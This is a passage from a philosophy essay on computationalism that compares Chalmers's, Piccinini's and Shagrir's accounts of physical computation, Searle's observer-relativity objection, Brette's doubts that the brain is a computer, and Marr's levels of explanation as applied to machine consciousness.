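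Chalmers's remedy is to treat a computation's state as a set of parts, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the computation's parts do. A computation with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, has 10<sup>1,000</sup> possible states, and the system must respond correctly in each. Chalmers estimates that an arbitrary set of physical states has less than one chance in (10<sup>1,000</sup>)<sup>10<sup>1,000</sup></sup> of meeting this condition, so Searle's wall almost certainly does not run WordStar.

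Anderson and Piccinini proposed a different test in 2024, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under this test, we should learn exactly as much about the course of the computation from a system's physical state as from its computational state. The rock fails because we can tell from the temperature, 20.2 degrees, that this is the second A, but we can't tell that from the label "A". A laptop passes because many slightly different voltages count as a 1, and knowing the exact voltage adds nothing to what we know about the computation. The clock and the input memory seem to fail for the same reason as the rock.

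Some philosophers object that what a system *would* have done cannot matter to consciousness. In 1989 Tim Maudlin imagined blocking a connection in a part of a system that was doing nothing at the time. Everything that actually happened would be the same, but the system would no longer implement the same computation. It is hard to believe that its experience would change. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* makes a related objection to Chalmers. These objections are a serious problem for the view that conscious experience is computation, but they are much less serious for abilities, because someone who answers "9" when we ask for 3 × 3 can multiply only if they would also have answered other questions correctly.

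### Searle's deeper objection

Searle expected that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall. His main objection is that computation depends on an observer. A carburettor is defined by its physical effects, so nobody claims they could make one out of pigeons. But people do claim that trained pigeons could be a computer, because a computer is anything whose states we can treat as 0s and 1s. Searle argues that no physical state is a 0 or a 1 until someone assigns it that role, so we could never discover that the brain is a computer in the way we discovered that the heart is a pump.

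An example in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* supports him. An electronic component has two inputs and one output, each at 0 or 5 volts, and the output is 5 volts only when both inputs are. If we let 5 volts stand for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the component computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we swap the labels, it computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing inside the component determines which labels are correct.

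But the labels cannot make the component compute just anything. One of the four combinations of inputs gives a different output from the other three. No way of naming the voltages turns this into the pattern needed to report whether the inputs differ, in which two combinations give one output and two give the other. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several computations and that we choose which of them to talk about, but he maintains that whether it implements any particular one is an objective fact. If he is right, observers supply only the names, and we could discover the structure of a brain.

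### Three accounts of computing

Chalmers holds that a physical system implements a computation when its pattern of cause and effect mirrors the computation's formal structure. On this account every system, including a planet or a stomach, implements some computation, even if only that of an automaton with a single state. But computing is not what makes a stomach digest, since a laptop could carry out the same computation without breaking down any food.

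Chalmers thinks that minds are different, and that anything which carried out the right computation would have one. His argument is roughly this:

1. Some properties depend only on the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. Flying is not one of them, because an aeroplane can keep the same pattern on the ground.
2. Belief, learning and perception are properties of this kind, because what makes something a belief is how it interacts with other states and with behaviour.
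3. Conscious experience is also a property of this kind.
4. If only finitely many states of each part matter, an automaton with parts can capture the whole pattern.
5. So anything that implements this automaton has the same mental properties, except for those, such as knowledge, that depend partly on the outside world.

Chalmers defends the third step by imagining a silicon circuit that does exactly what some of your neurons do, and a switch that puts one or the other in control. If experience depended on the material, flipping the switch might change what you see from red to blue, but you would not notice because the rest of your brain would work as before. Chalmers finds this absurd. His argument is not conclusive, because someone who agrees with Searle that experience depends on biology could accept that such changes would go unnoticed.

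The fourth step makes this version of computationalism very broad. It is compatible with both Sternberg's serial model of memory search and Townsend's parallel one. Even a brain that worked like Watt's governor would count as computing, provided that infinitely fine differences in its state did not matter. Chalmers regards this breadth as an advantage, but psychologists can learn little from the theory until they specify *which* computation the mind carries out.

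Piccinini has a narrower account, on which a computing system is a mechanism that has the function of processing "vehicles" (whatever the mechanism works on, such as strings of voltages) according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences between parts of the vehicle and not on what the vehicle is made of, a condition he calls medium-independence. *Miscomputing Individualistically* illustrates this with corkscrews. There are many ways to remove a cork, but they all need a cork and a bottle, so removing corks is not medium-independent. Addition is medium-independent because we can do it with gears, water or electricity. On this account, digestion is not computation because it needs food, and a planet does not compute because it has no function.

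Piccinini's account has the advantage of allowing for mistakes. If a faulty calculator displays 13 for 7 + 5, his account implies, as we would ordinarily say, that it has failed to do what it is for, whereas Chalmers's implies that it has correctly implemented some other computation. Maley objects that medium-independence can be read in two ways, one of which makes too many things compute, while the other makes it difficult to count what neurons do as computation.

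On the semantic account, a system computes only if it processes representations, which are states that stand for something. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, supports the account with a study from neuroscience. He argues that neuroscientists describe the brain as computing when they want to explain regularities in the information its electrical signals carry. A laptop can also count as computing on this account because its signals carry information, but a planet usually does not because its positions do not usually stand for anything.

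Chalmers objects that a Turing machine with a randomly chosen table may have no sensible interpretation, although a physical system could still implement it. The semantic account also needs an explanation of why a state stands for one thing and not another. Engineers and users can decide what a laptop's states stand for, but the brain has no outside user. If representation always depended on an observer, Searle's objection would apply again in a stronger form.

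The accounts classify four familiar things as follows:

| Account | Planet | Stomach | Laptop | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any labelling will do (Putnam's argument) | Computes almost anything | Computes almost anything | Computes almost anything | Computes almost anything |
| Matching causal structure (Chalmers) | Computes, but its orbit does not depend on this | Computes, but does not digest because of it | Computes | Computes, and has a mind because of it |
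| Mechanism that processes vehicles by rule (Piccinini) | Does not compute | Does not compute | Computes | Computes, if neural signals are medium-independent |
| Representation (Shagrir) | Does not compute | Does not compute | Computes | Computes, if neural signals represent things |

We should be careful about treating the last column as evidence for computationalism. According to *Review of Physical Computation*, Shagrir's review of Piccinini's 2015 book, a good account of computation must classify natural neural networks as computing and digestive and planetary systems as not computing. Philosophers who apply this test have already assumed that brains compute. Evidence would have to come from studies showing that neural signals meet an account's conditions.

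### Whether the brain is a computer

Richards and Lillicrap (2022) argued that disputes about whether the brain is a computer are mostly about what "computer" means. Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, quotes the definition they favour, "some physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function". The brain seems to qualify easily, because a person with enough time and paper can follow the instruction table of any Turing machine.

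This definition concerns which functions a system can compute, not how it computes them. Calling the brain a computer in this sense is therefore much closer to the computability claim than to computationalism. But the definition requires that the brain can compute every computable function, while the computability claim is that every function of human intelligence is computable. If Penrose is right, the computability claim is false, but people still satisfy the definition because they can do sums by rote.

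Brette objects that a computer is something people can program. A large pile of electronic parts could "in theory" compute any computable function if somebody wired it correctly, but the pile is not a computer. He makes the same objection to McCulloch and Pitts's networks, which can carry out any logical function only because a modeller is free to choose the strengths of the connections. In a brain, biological processes change the connections, and nobody sets them to carry out a chosen program.

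He considers several candidates for the brain's programmer. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield thought that the brain is literally a computer because a separate mind programs it, a view few neuroscientists now hold. Evolution selects among random changes and does not write instructions to reach a goal. Learning follows particular biological rules, so a cat cannot program itself to play chess.

These are good reasons to deny that the brain is a programmable computer, but people can follow instructions. In 2022 Brette allowed that an educated person doing multiplication is literally, though trivially, a computer. In the newer book from which *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* is taken, Brette denies that a person could be a computer in any literal sense. The earlier position is more plausible, since giving a clerk a list of instructions is very much like programming. Chalmers calls the ability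 to follow instructions "fairly incidental" and thinks computationalists need to show only that the brain carries out the right computations, not that it is a computer.

A physical system does not have to be programmable to compute. An engineer could build the machine that adds one to a binary number with its three-row table fixed in the wiring. Nobody could program it, but it would still carry out a Turing computation. Kleiner (2024) argues in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* that if consciousness is a computation, it cannot be a Turing computation, because some conscious animals cannot run programs. This follows only if everything that carries out a Turing computation can also run programs, and the adding machine cannot.

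Brette's other objection, which bears more directly on computationalism, is that anyone who says the brain runs algorithms should identify the elementary operations that make up those algorithms. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes. Like the equations for Watt's governor, they are a model and not a list of steps that the system carries out.

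This objection doesn't refute Chalmers or Piccinini, because neither requires a computing system to follow a list of steps. Piccinini's account includes analog computers, and in *There Are Many Kinds of Computing Systems* he complains about critics who conclude that the computational theory is wrong because the brain is not a Turing machine. But when neuroscientists say that the brain "computes" where a sound is coming from, Brette can fairly ask what this adds to saying that we hear where it is coming from. It might add that some neural signal represents the location, or that the brain determines it through a particular series of steps. These are different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

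### Functions, algorithms and physical structure

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies objections to conscious machines, sorts them into three levels based on the work of the vision scientist David Marr:

| Level | What it describes | Views at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which outputs go with which inputs | Turing's approach to intelligence; the claim that people exceed every Turing machine |
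| 2 | Which algorithm or organization produces the outputs | The computationalism of Chalmers and Piccinini |
| 3 | What physical structure carries out the process | The view that biology is essential to consciousness |

The computability claim belongs at level 1 and computationalism, as most philosophers understand it, at level 2. Marr called level 1 the "computational" level, which makes the two claims easy to confuse. Someone who says that psychologists should give a computational account of vision, in Marr's sense, may mean only that they should specify the function.

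The classification puts Putnam's argument at level 3, but the argument mainly threatens level 2. For automata with inputs, Putnam claimed that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements the automaton. If this were true, a system's inputs and outputs would settle which automaton it implements, and computationalism would be only a claim about behaviour. Block's lookup table and a thinking person would count as the same. Chalmers's requirement of separate, interacting parts keeps the two levels apart.

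How finely we divide a system into parts also affects where level 2 ends. The classification reproduces an example of three devices, each with three units that are on or off. All three devices count inputs, respond to every eighth one, and go through eight overall states in the same way, but their units affect one another differently. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so it treats the devices differently. It implies that the third splits into two smaller systems and is not a single whole.

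The classification treats this as a difference in physical structure, at level 3. The devices implement the same automaton if we look only at their overall states. But on Chalmers's account, the three patterns of influence among the units correspond to three different computations, so the difference belongs at level 2. Chandaria and colleagues avoid the choice by extending Marr's three levels to five, with a separate level for causal structure below computation. The three devices would presumably match at the behavioural and computational levels of this scheme and differ at the level of causal structure.
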